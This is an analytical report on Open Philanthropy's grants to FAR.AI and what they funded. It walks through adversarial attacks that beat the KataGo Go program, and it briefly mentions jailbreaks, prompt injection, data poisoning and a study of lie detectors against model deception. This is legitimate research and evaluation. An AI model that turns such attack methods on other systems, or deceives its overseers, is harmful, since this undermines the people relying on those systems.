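# Open Philanthropy's Grants to FAR.AI: Amounts, Reasons and Results

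## What Open Philanthropy paid FAR.AI and the reasons it gave

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It started in 2022 and is led by Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher. It does its own research, including a well-known attack on programs that play the board game Go, and runs workshops and a shared office for others in the field.

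Open Philanthropy, one of FAR.AI's main funders, recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy's staff choose the grants and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so both organisations have published entries for the same grants. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after all the dated grants below were made. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has given over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz and has funded AI safety since 2015.

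Open Philanthropy has funded FAR.AI on different terms. FAR.AI may spend general support on any part of its work, from salaries to rent. An earmarked grant pays for one stated purpose, such as an office or a workshop. A pass-through grant goes to FAR.AI mainly so that it can fund or host the work of people outside its own team. An outsider can infer from general support that the funder trusts an organisation's judgement about how to spend the money, but can't infer this from a grant for an office, because the funder may only want the office.

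### Money for FAR.AI's own work

FAR.AI received three grants for general support, totaling $3,245,000. The first was $625,000 in December 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. The second was $460,000 in July 2023. The third, awarded in April 2024, was $2,160,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*.

Most of the rest had a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, for example, describes support for FAR.Futures, a programme of events and outreach meant to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance. The largest award, $28,675,000 over three years, came in September 2025 and pays for research and a new governance team. Longterm Wiki's *General Support*, an unofficial catalogue, rounds that award to $29 million and a $6.65 million field-building grant from April 2025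 to $6.7 million.

In the tables, "AI risk" means Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. "Capacity building" means its programme on global catastrophic risks capacity building, which funds the people and institutions a field needs. A dash means the row's source doesn't include that detail.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
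| Dec 2022 | $625,000 | – | General support | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2023 | $280,000 | – | FAR.Labs, the shared office in Berkeley | AI risk | Good Ventures |
| Jul 2023 | $460,000 | – | General support | AI risk | Good Ventures |
| 2023 | $166,500 | – | Two-day Alignment Workshop before the NeurIPS machine-learning conference | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Apr 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | General support | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
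| Apr 2024 | $1,800,000 | 2 years | FAR.Futures | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $1,700,000 | 3 years | FAR.Labs | Capacity building | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $2,420,253 | 2 years | Expanding communications and outreach | AI risk | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2025 | $6,650,000 | – | FAR.Futures | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Sep 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | Research and a governance team | – | Longterm Wiki |

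The earmarked grants in this table add up to $41,691,753, nearly thirteen times the general support.

The 2024 general-support grant is much larger than the two before it, mostly because it covers a longer period. It provides $720,000 a year for three years. The first two grants totaled $1,085,000, or about $814,000 a year over the sixteen months between the first grant and the third. This comparison is rough because neither of the early grants has a published term, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy's unrestricted funding stayed about level while its earmarked funding multiplied.

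### Money for other people's work

The second table holds the pass-through grants, along with some small research grants built around one outside researcher or a public contest.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | $425,800 | – | Salaries and equipment for projects on misalignment in language models, led by Ethan Perez | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
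| Aug 2022 | $463,693 | 18 months | Further research on the same subject, led by Perez | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Dec 2022 | $49,500 | – | Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Dec 2022 | $50,000 | – | Interpretability research with Alex Tamkin | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2023 | $100,000 | – | Tamkin's project on a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
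| Jan 2024 | $645,750 | – | Alignment projects by independent researchers, with Perez as mentor | AI risk | Good Ventures |
| Jun 2024 | $12,000,000 | – | Regranting to outside researchers | – | *Grantmaking* |
| Jul 2024 | $680,000, first published as $2,400,000 | – | More projects with Perez as mentor | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |

Perez is an AI safety researcher, and Tamkin held one of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships. The March 2023 date for Tamkin's second grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry.

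FAR.AI did not yet exist when the 2021 grant was made. Open Philanthropy lists the recipient as the Fund for Alignment Research, FAR.AI's earlier name. Good Ventures lists the same grant, with the same amount and the same plan for Perez to hire four engineers, but names the recipient as the Language Model Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy most likely relabelled its entry after the project moved into the new organisation. Without that grant, the second table totals $13,988,943.

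Unlike with the Perez grants, FAR.AI decides who receives the $12 million. It explains on its *Grantmaking* page that it has little capacity to evaluate applicants, so it considers only researchers nominated by established experts. It names four recipients. Nicholas Tomlin, at Berkeley, studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. Wenbo Guo, at Santa Barbara, is building automated tests that attack language models during training and in use. Ashwinee Panda, at Maryland, works on making alignment hold up against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, works on several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and prompt injection. FAR.AI doesn't list the amounts they received, so it is unknown how much of the $12 million has reached researchers.

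Giving FAR.AI that much money to distribute implies that Open Philanthropy had some confidence in FAR.AI's judgement of other people's research. It is weaker evidence of how Open Philanthropy rated FAR.AI's own research. In the Perez grants, even the choice of projects seems to have been mostly Perez's, and FAR.AI may have done little more than host the work.

### Why a single total misleads

The seventeen grants since FAR.AI's founding total about $58.9 million. That total is a poor measure of what FAR.AI's research cost, because nearly a quarter of it went to the grants in the second table and almost half is a single three-year award from September 2025, which has most of its term left. General support makes up less than 6% of the total.

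Through the end of 2023, the dated grants for FAR.AI's own work came to $1,531,500, including $446,500 for the office and the workshop. Comparing the research from those years with $58.9 million would be misleading, mainly because that sum includes money that arrived long afterwards.

Open Philanthropy's share of FAR.AI's funding also appears to have grown. In July 2023, when Open Philanthropy awarded $460,000, the Future of Life Institute's *FAR AI, Inc* (2023) announced $1,858,000 in general support, about four times as much. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and four others as the principal supporters of the 2025 commitments, without giving their shares, and presents the diversity of FAR.AI's funding as a source of independence. Yet Coefficient Giving's two 2025 awards alone total $35.3 million, so it supplied nearly all of the funding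 unless FAR.AI's total was far above $30 million.

### Amounts that changed, and grants that may be missing

Open Philanthropy first published the July 2024 Perez grant as $2.4 million, but Longterm Wiki now lists it as $680,000. Open Philanthropy's site still shows the old figure in a summary of the grant beside the 2022 general-support entry. Using that figure overstates the total by $1.72 million.

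Open Philanthropy has not published a reason for the reduction. The projects may have shrunk, the money may have reached the researchers in another way, or the first figure may have been wrong. The grant paid for work under Perez, so the reduction is not good evidence that Open Philanthropy was dissatisfied with FAR.AI.

The amount of the 2024 general-support grant also changed. Good Ventures notes that it "was updated in July 2025" but does not give the earlier figure, so the $2,160,000 in the table may include money the funder added more than a year after the original decision, or may be what remained after a reduction. The 2023 dates are also slightly inconsistent. Open Philanthropy describes the workshop grant as following its "August 2023 support", while Good Ventures dates that summer's general-support grant to July. Either these are the same grant, dated a month apart, or there was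 another grant in August.

Apart from the 2021 grant, the two tables list seventeen grants. Longterm Wiki also counts seventeen grants to FAR.AI, plus one from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The match is some evidence that the tables are complete, though Longterm Wiki names only ten of its seventeen. The latest grant it shows is from September 2025, and it hasn't been updated since May 2026, so it could easily be missing a grant made later in 2026.

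Some grants may never have been made public, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tallies giving in the field, notes that Coefficient Giving also makes AI safety grants it does not publish. New grants may also be harder to trace. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that its programmes were becoming funds open to other donors, and that each fund would list its own featured grants, replacing the single central database.

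### The published reasons

Open Philanthropy gave one sentence of reasons for its general support of FAR.AI. In 2022 it wrote that FAR.AI "works to incubate and accelerate research agendas" so that AI systems will be more trustworthy and beneficial to society. The 2024 entry repeats that sentence word for word, for a grant more than three times as large. The 2023 entry does not describe FAR.AI.

This is a very thin rationale. The sentence describes what FAR.AI does in terms that would fit many other AI safety organisations. It contains no argument that FAR.AI does the work well, or that the work would go undone without the grant. The Future of Life Institute came closer to giving a reason in 2023, when it described FAR.AI as supporting projects too large for academics to lead or too unprofitable to interest companies. That description identifies a gap a donor might want to fill, although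 it too may be largely FAR.AI's own account of itself.

The entries for earmarked grants are more specific about what the money buys. The entry for Tamkin's second grant describes the kind of neural network the project was meant to produce, and the FAR.Labs entries identify an office and its intended users. None of them explains why Open Philanthropy chose FAR.AI, what result would count as success, or what doubts the staff had, and none compares FAR.AI with other grantees.

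Such comparisons probably exist. Coefficient Giving says that when a cause's ultimate goals are hard to measure, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and "stack ranking", which means ranking candidate grants by merit. It gives the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe as an example, and reducing risk from advanced AI is similarly hard to measure. If the staff ranked FAR.AI against its peers, the ranking would explain far more than the published sentence does, but Coefficient Giving has not published any such ranking or any forecasts the staff made about the grants.

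Open Philanthropy also wrote brief entries for other grantees. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but Coefficient Giving later wrote that this degree of openness "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. Some entries for other grantees do have informative labels. One is an "exit grant" of $582,000 to an organisation called FABRIC, to cover about one more year of operations, and others are "experimental grants", which received less vetting than usual. FAR.AI's general-support entries have neither label, but this counts only slightly in its favour because most entries for other grantees have no label either.

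### The move to the capacity-building programme

Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme made the general-support grants of 2022 and 2023, and its capacity-building programme made the third in 2024. Funding for FAR.Labs also moved from the AI risk programme in 2023 to the capacity-building programme in 2024.

The move could mean that the funder had come to value FAR.AI more for bringing people into the field than for its research, but an internal decision about which team should handle which grantee would explain it equally well. A shared office is an obvious fit for a programme that builds up a field, and FAR.Futures went to the same programme in April 2024. But the general support remained unrestricted, so FAR.AI could spend all of it on research, and the funder's description of the organisation still mentioned only research agendas.

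FAR.AI's general support appears to have moved to the capacity-building programme by April 2024, and staff there presumably assessed the grant by the programme's standards. The AI risk programme kept funding FAR.AI, making the Perez grant three months later. It also paid the $2.4 million for communications and outreach, which seems closer to field-building than to research.

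## The Go experiments and FAR.AI's other research

FAR.AI's best-known research is on the board game Go. In November 2022 a team from FAR.AI, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a very weak Go player could reliably beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than the best humans. The team spent much of the next two years studying how fundamental KataGo's weakness was and whether anyone could fix it.

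In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a top-100 European player with no search, and like the best humans with only 64 visits.

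### How the attacker learned

Go programs usually train by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses, and trained the attacker only on the moves it made itself. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies.

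The attacker started out playing at random, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength and learned little. The researchers began with an early version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. Training the attacker took 34 million steps, or 0.3% of the number used to train KataGo.

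That small share matters because a program trained for longer than KataGo might win simply by being better at Go, which would not reveal a flaw. This attacker was so bad at Go that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by more than 250 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

The attacker's success depended heavily on how much KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues also tried a more compute-intensive version of the attack, which predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's search as well as its network.

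| KataGo's visits | How the attacker predicted replies | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Network only | Over 99% (999 of 1,000 games) |
| 32 | Network only | 80% |
| 32 | Network and search | Over 99% |
| 64 | Network only, with 4,096 visits of its own | 54% |
| 64 | Network and search | 49% |
| 128 | Network and search | Under 10% |

### The objection from Go players

To win these games, the attacker claimed a small corner of the board, let KataGo take the rest, and scattered a few easily captured stones across KataGo's territory. KataGo, far ahead, passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game.

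The researchers scored the games under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply automatically. Under these rules KataGo got no points for an area that still had enemy stones in it, even if those stones were doomed. Human players would have agreed that the stones were dead, removed them, and declared KataGo the winner by a wide margin.

Many Go players thought this made the result worthless. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, commented on Reddit that the attack seemed to exploit the documentation and implementation of the scoring rules more than KataGo itself. Pelrine later joined the project as a co-author.

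The objection was partly right. KataGo had not played badly by human standards, and hardly anyone runs it with so little search. But it had trained under several sets of rules, including ones that would have scored these games as losses, and its network took the rules in force as an input. With more search, KataGo found that passing would lose and kept playing, so the network's evaluation of the position was wrong. In a sample of 250 games, the network put KataGo's chance of winning after its last move above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

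Wang and colleagues also found that the attacker lost all 1,600 test games when they barred KataGo from passing until its territory was completely secure. Because a single rule could remove the flaw, and 128 visits mostly eliminated it, the flaw was not much of a warning about advanced AI.

### The attack on encircling groups

The team next trained an attacker against a version of KataGo that would not make the passing mistake, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. This attack answered the objection because KataGo loses the stones on the board, which leaves no dispute about scoring. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond the Board* that they disclosed this "cyclic" attack in December 2022.

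The attack also worked when KataGo searched much more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, 64 times the setting that Wang and colleagues had compared to the best humans. The 0.3% figure does not apply to this attack, which took far more computing to find. The attacker needed over 500 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor before it could reliably exploit KataGo even at 256 visits, though KataGo's own training had taken more than 10,000 such days.

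The finished study appeared in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with a bolder title and stronger evidence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. Pelrine did so against KataGo running at 100,000 visits. The earlier passing attack was much harder to copy by hand, and the researchers managed it only with a KataGo setting that makes the program more likely to pass.

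The strategy also worked against other programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The attacker itself won only a few percent of games against programs it had not trained on, but Pelrine could adapt the strategy to several of them, which suggests that they share the same underlying mistake.

The method was not very new. Gleave had published similar attacks on simulated robots in 2020, and specialists in multi-agent learning already knew that training by self-play can leave a program exploitable. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method was not a conceptual breakthrough. Their contribution was to show that a program could be far better than any human at a game and still lose to a strategy that would not fool an amateur.

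### Three attempts at a defence

The 2024 follow-up tested whether a serious attempt could remove the flaw. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already started on the simplest defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The patched KataGo no longer lost any games to the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the patched program, which raised its win rate back to as much as 92% with 8% of the computing used for the defence. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position.

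For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, but it remained weak against attackers it had not trained against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and the researchers did not have enough of it to train KataGo against many different ones.

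The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might fail to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a new program around a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, but it was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

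| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
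| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did better than the attackers' highest win rates suggest. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported that attackers won 91% of games against the first defence and 81% against the second, but both figures come from tests at 512 visits. The attacker that won 81% of those games won only 4% at 4,096 visits. With enough search, the first two defences made KataGo considerably harder to beat. It still lost a large share of games to attackers that took much less compute to train, through a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid.

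The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't describe the programs people were using in 2025 and 2026. Wu had been adding new attacks to KataGo's training as the researchers found them, so the 2024 attackers may well fail against later versions. A newly trained attacker might still succeed, since retrained attackers had some success against the patched versions of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. It would be a little surprising if more training of the same kind had removed the weakness completely.

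### From Go to language models

Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix this problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little prospect in the near term of fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to release information they are meant to withhold.

The argument has some force because Go should be an easy case for defenders. KataGo is much further above human level at Go than chatbots were at most tasks in 2024. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas a chatbot's user can type anything. Beating strange opponents is part of playing Go well, so a defender doesn't have to give up ordinary performance to gain safety, but a chatbot that refuses more requests may become less useful. The defenders in Go also knew exactly which mistake they were trying to remove.

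I would separate two conclusions here.

The Go results are a clear counterexample to the idea that a system becomes robust simply by becoming very capable. They are weaker evidence that flaws in language models will be hard to fix, because those flaws may have different causes from the flaws in Go systems.

The Go results may not apply to language models. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against itself and so rarely sees bizarre strategies. Language models learn largely from human text, so their blind spots probably have other origins. The Go attackers could also practise endlessly against an opponent that never changed. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks and update the model, a kind of defence that Tseng and colleagues suggest but did not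 test. Developers who release a model's weights for anyone to download lose most of that protection.

Experiments on language models are better evidence than the analogy with Go. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a FAR.AI study presented at ICML in 2025, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training, which fits the Go results. But larger models needed fewer examples to learn from attacks and coped better with modified attacks they had not seen, which is more encouraging than anything in the Go work. Attackers still kept pace with defenders in some settings and had the advantage in others.

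Outside researchers took the Go results seriously, but not all of them drew Gleave's conclusion. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the results some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Huan Zhang, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought they mainly showed how poorly people understand the systems they build. Wu, whose program was the target, accepted that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst case.

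### Which grants could have paid for the Go work

Open Philanthropy's general support cannot have paid for the original result, because the first paper appeared in November 2022 and Open Philanthropy dates its first general-support grant to December. The grant is also unlikely to have paid for much of the discovery of the cyclic attack, which the team disclosed in December.

Open Philanthropy had made earlier grants to FAR.AI, in October 2021 and August 2022, but they were for Ethan Perez's research on language models. They may have helped the young organisation get started, which is a weaker link than funding the Go experiments. The acknowledgements in the November 2022 paper list three colleagues and no funder. Several of its authors were at Berkeley or MIT, and Gleave listed both Berkeley and FAR.AI as affiliations, so other institutions probably paid part of the cost.

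The Go paper could instead have helped FAR.AI win the December grant. The timing allows this, but a funder may spend months on a decision before the award date, and Open Philanthropy's published reason for the grant does not mention Go.

General support probably paid for some of the later work. The first grant arrived in time for the months before the ICML paper, when the team retrained its attacker against the patched KataGo and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The evidence is stronger for the 2024 follow-up. According to its funding disclosure, Tseng, McLean and Gleave worked on it as FAR.AI employees, supported by "FAR.AI's unrestricted funds". Pelrine and Wang had separate funding.

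Open Philanthropy provided some of those unrestricted funds, but by July 2023 the Future of Life Institute had given more. The three-year grant that Good Ventures dates to April 2024 came only two months before the follow-up appeared, so it could have paid for little more than the final tests. Open Philanthropy therefore deserves part of the credit for the follow-up, but presenting the discovery itself as a result of its grants would be misleading.

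The grants for the office, the workshops and the Perez projects had other purposes, and the large research award of September 2025 came after both papers.

### The rest of the research

Go is a small part of what FAR.AI has published. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) counted 13 papers between the organisation's start in July 2022 and December 2023, including papers published at ICML and at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) counted 12 papers released that year. If the two lists don't overlap, FAR.AI released 25 papers in two and a half years.

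The counts are a poor measure of what general support paid for. FAR.AI's 2023 examples include work on inverse scaling, the subject of a contest that Open Philanthropy funded separately, and "codebook features", an interpretability method that appears to come from Alex Tamkin's separately funded project. Some of the 13 papers therefore came from small earmarked grants, and outside researchers led at least part of that work. The count also gives a minor paper the same weight as the Go study.

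In one 2024 project, FAR.AI studied how a neural network learns to plan ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and tried to interpret and steer its plans. FAR.AI has also tested the safeguards on commercial language models and found serious weaknesses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that using a lie detector to pick out suspicious answers during training left less undetected deception in larger models (14%) than in the smallest (34%). However, it also found that detectors trained on mismatched data wrongly flagged many honest answers.

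The clearest case of someone else using FAR.AI's research is Wu's work on KataGo. Wu changed the program's training in response to the first cyclic attack, and in February 2024 added positions from two of the newer attackers. This is stronger evidence of influence than press coverage, because a developer with no stake in FAR.AI's success judged the flaw worth fixing. A separate group of researchers also used cyclic positions from the original study to test a Go program with a hybrid network, and found it more robust than one with a conventional network but still vulnerable.

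In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made Gleave an early-career fellow in its AI2050 programme, as FAR.AI announced in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). The fellowship suggests that Open Philanthropy is not the only funder that thinks highly of Gleave as a researcher, though the award was for Gleave individually and not for FAR.AI's research as a whole.

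## Who came to the workshops and who used the Berkeley office

Other researchers can read and test FAR.AI's papers, but its workshops and shared office are harder to judge because most of the public evidence about them is headcounts that FAR.AI itself published.

### The Alignment Workshop

The Alignment Workshop is a one- or two-day meeting on AI safety, often held just before a large machine-learning conference in the same city. According to *Alignment Workshop talks*, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, not FAR.AI, organised the first one. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) dates it to February 2023 and puts attendance at 80. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, recalled that "we held the first Alignment Workshop", but FAR.AI's round-up of 2023 counted only two workshops that year, apparently a later one in New Orleans and a small international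 meeting. The attendance of 80 in San Francisco was therefore not a result of Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI.

FAR.AI hosted the New Orleans workshop in December 2023, with $166,500 from Open Philanthropy. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports 149 participants from AI companies, universities such as Berkeley and MIT, nonprofits and government agencies. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, gave the keynote, and the programme had 12 other presentations and 25 very short "lightning talks". *What's New at FAR.AI* gives attendance as 140, but it is dated nine days before the workshop, so 140 may be the number FAR.AI expected.

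| Workshop | Dates | Participants | Conference nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 10–11 Dec 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 Jul 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 Oct 2024 | 160 | – |
| Singapore | 23 Apr 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 Dec 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 Mar 2026 | Over 200 | – |
| Seoul | 6 Jul 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

The format has changed little. Vienna had 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks, and nearly 100 people stayed for an informal "unconference" the next day, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Tan (2024) writes in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* that the Santa Cruz meeting added evening discussions, including one on the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists more than 40 presentations in one day. The San Diego programme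 included a panel of the main funders of alignment research, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

FAR.AI's accounts of these events don't break participants down by employer, so the speaker lists are the best guide to who came. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists 34 speakers, including eight from Google DeepMind and six from the European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, and a panel that included staff of the British, Korean and EU bodies. Governments and China seem to have had a larger place on these programmes than in New Orleans.

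The seven workshops had roughly 1,300 attendances in total, but FAR.AI reached fewer people than that because some came to several workshops. Stephen Casper, who had praised the Go results, spoke at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took part in five of the seven. Repeat visits are a good sign that people find the workshops useful.

FAR.AI has sometimes described its attendance generously. *2024 Year in Review* called the Vienna and Bay Area workshops FAR.AI's "largest-ever", though Vienna was smaller than New Orleans. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* claimed that FAR.AI's events had convened "thousands" of researchers and policymakers. The five workshops up to then had fewer than 900 attendances in total. The count would reach thousands only if it included FAR.AI's other conferences and perhaps the open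 parties, which drew over 500 guests in New Orleans and about 250 in Vienna.

### The International Dialogue and the policy conferences

In 2023 FAR.AI also helped run the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of prominent scientists from different countries. Bengio convened it with Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI's partners were CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation. The participants issued a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations. FAR.AI has given two figures for the combined attendance at its 2023 events, about 150 and over 160, so the Dialogue probably had only ten or twenty participants.

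The Safe AI Forum ran two more Dialogues in 2024. FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor, which means it provided the team's legal and financial structure, so FAR.AI's part in those meetings may have been mostly administrative.

FAR.AI's policy conferences are much larger. The first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference brought more than 150 people to Washington in mid-2025. FAR.AI organised it with the RAND Corporation and two other think tanks. Congressman Bill Foster was a keynote speaker, and the proposals on the programme included his bill to require location checks on AI chips to counter smuggling. Foster's presence is evidence that the conference could attract legislators, but the bill was not a product of the meeting. The second conference, in March 2026, drew over 200 people, according to *The Deception Problem* (2026). *From Discovery to Deployment* also describes a half-day workshop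 for journalists in November 2025.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR.AI said it wanted above all to give people a good place to work with few distractions. It also hoped for a friendly culture open to many viewpoints, and for collaborations between members and outsiders. Researchers could apply, as could people working on advocacy or fundraising for AI safety.

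Membership reached about 30 by October 2023 and about 40 by December, within FAR.AI's target of 40 to 50. In autumn 2025, FAR.AI still gave the figure as "over 40" in a job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, so membership had grown little in two years, possibly because the office was close to full.

Most of the early members belonged to four "anchor" organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* lists AI Impacts (a research group), MATS (a training programme for new AI safety researchers) and FAR.AI itself among the office's users. The membership figures are hard to interpret because they may include FAR.AI's own staff. FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff in December 2023 and more than 30 by autumn 2025. Some may have worked elsewhere, but if most had desks at FAR.Labs and FAR.AI counted them as members, outsiders may have been a minority by 2025. In that case, part of the money for a shared office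 would in effect have paid for FAR.AI's own office.

According to *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships cost enough to cover the office's expenses. *Programs* doesn't give the price. Members get a desk, meeting rooms, and daily lunch and dinner, and FAR.Labs hosts a weekly seminar. In 2024 the office had more than 1,000 visitor-days, or about four visitors per working day.

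### What the grants cost per person

Dividing the $166,500 workshop grant by 140 attendees gives about $1,190 each. With Tan's count of 149, it is about $1,120.

Neither figure is the full cost of the workshop. FAR.AI's staff spent time organising it, and their salaries may have come from general support. Other donors may have contributed, or participants may have paid fees. Many participants, or their employers, probably paid for the travel. However, some of the grant may have gone on the evening party, which had more than three times as many people as the workshop.

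The same sum is not possible for the later workshops, because Open Philanthropy funded FAR.Futures as a whole, including outreach and other programmes.

The 2024 office grant was $1.7 million over three years, or about $567,000 a year. With 40 members, that is about $14,000 per member each year.

Members also pay fees, so the $14,000 is a subsidy rather than the cost of a desk. In 2023 FAR.AI said that fees covered the daily costs of the office, which ran "at cost/a slight loss", and that grants would pay for programmes, visitors and workshops. If that was still true in 2024, most of the $14,000 was not for members' desks. But visitors alone can hardly have used up the grant, which would come to more than $500 per visitor-day in 2024. Some of it probably went on staff, events or rent.

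### Whether anyone's work changed

FAR.AI does not appear to have published a participant survey with a sample size and response rate for any of these events, or a follow-up study of what people did afterwards. Tan reported "positive feedback" from New Orleans but gave no numbers.

FAR.AI's *Events* page quotes five people who praise its work, and all five had some connection to it. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Brad Knox of the University of Texas had each served on a workshop's programme committee. Bengio and Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face, had been speakers. James Fox works for Schmidt Sciences, which funds FAR.AI. Their praise is poor evidence about the typical participant, though it may well be sincere, since busy people don't usually keep coming to events they find useless.

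*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), by a newcomer to the field, describes the London workshop in more detail. The writer was on a research fellowship in Cambridge, studying how to tell whether a language model has lost dangerous knowledge or only stopped expressing it. They had three or four scheduled one-to-one meetings a day and asked many people the same technical question. Two of them independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the project as if reviewing a paper. Another researcher suggested a possible collaboration.

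This is one person's report, written in the same month as the workshop, and the collaboration was only a possibility. Still, it describes a plausible way for a workshop to improve research. The writer found the conversations more valuable than the talks, which matters because FAR.AI posts recordings of the talks online for free. But the writer was already working on AI safety, so the workshop did not bring them into the field.

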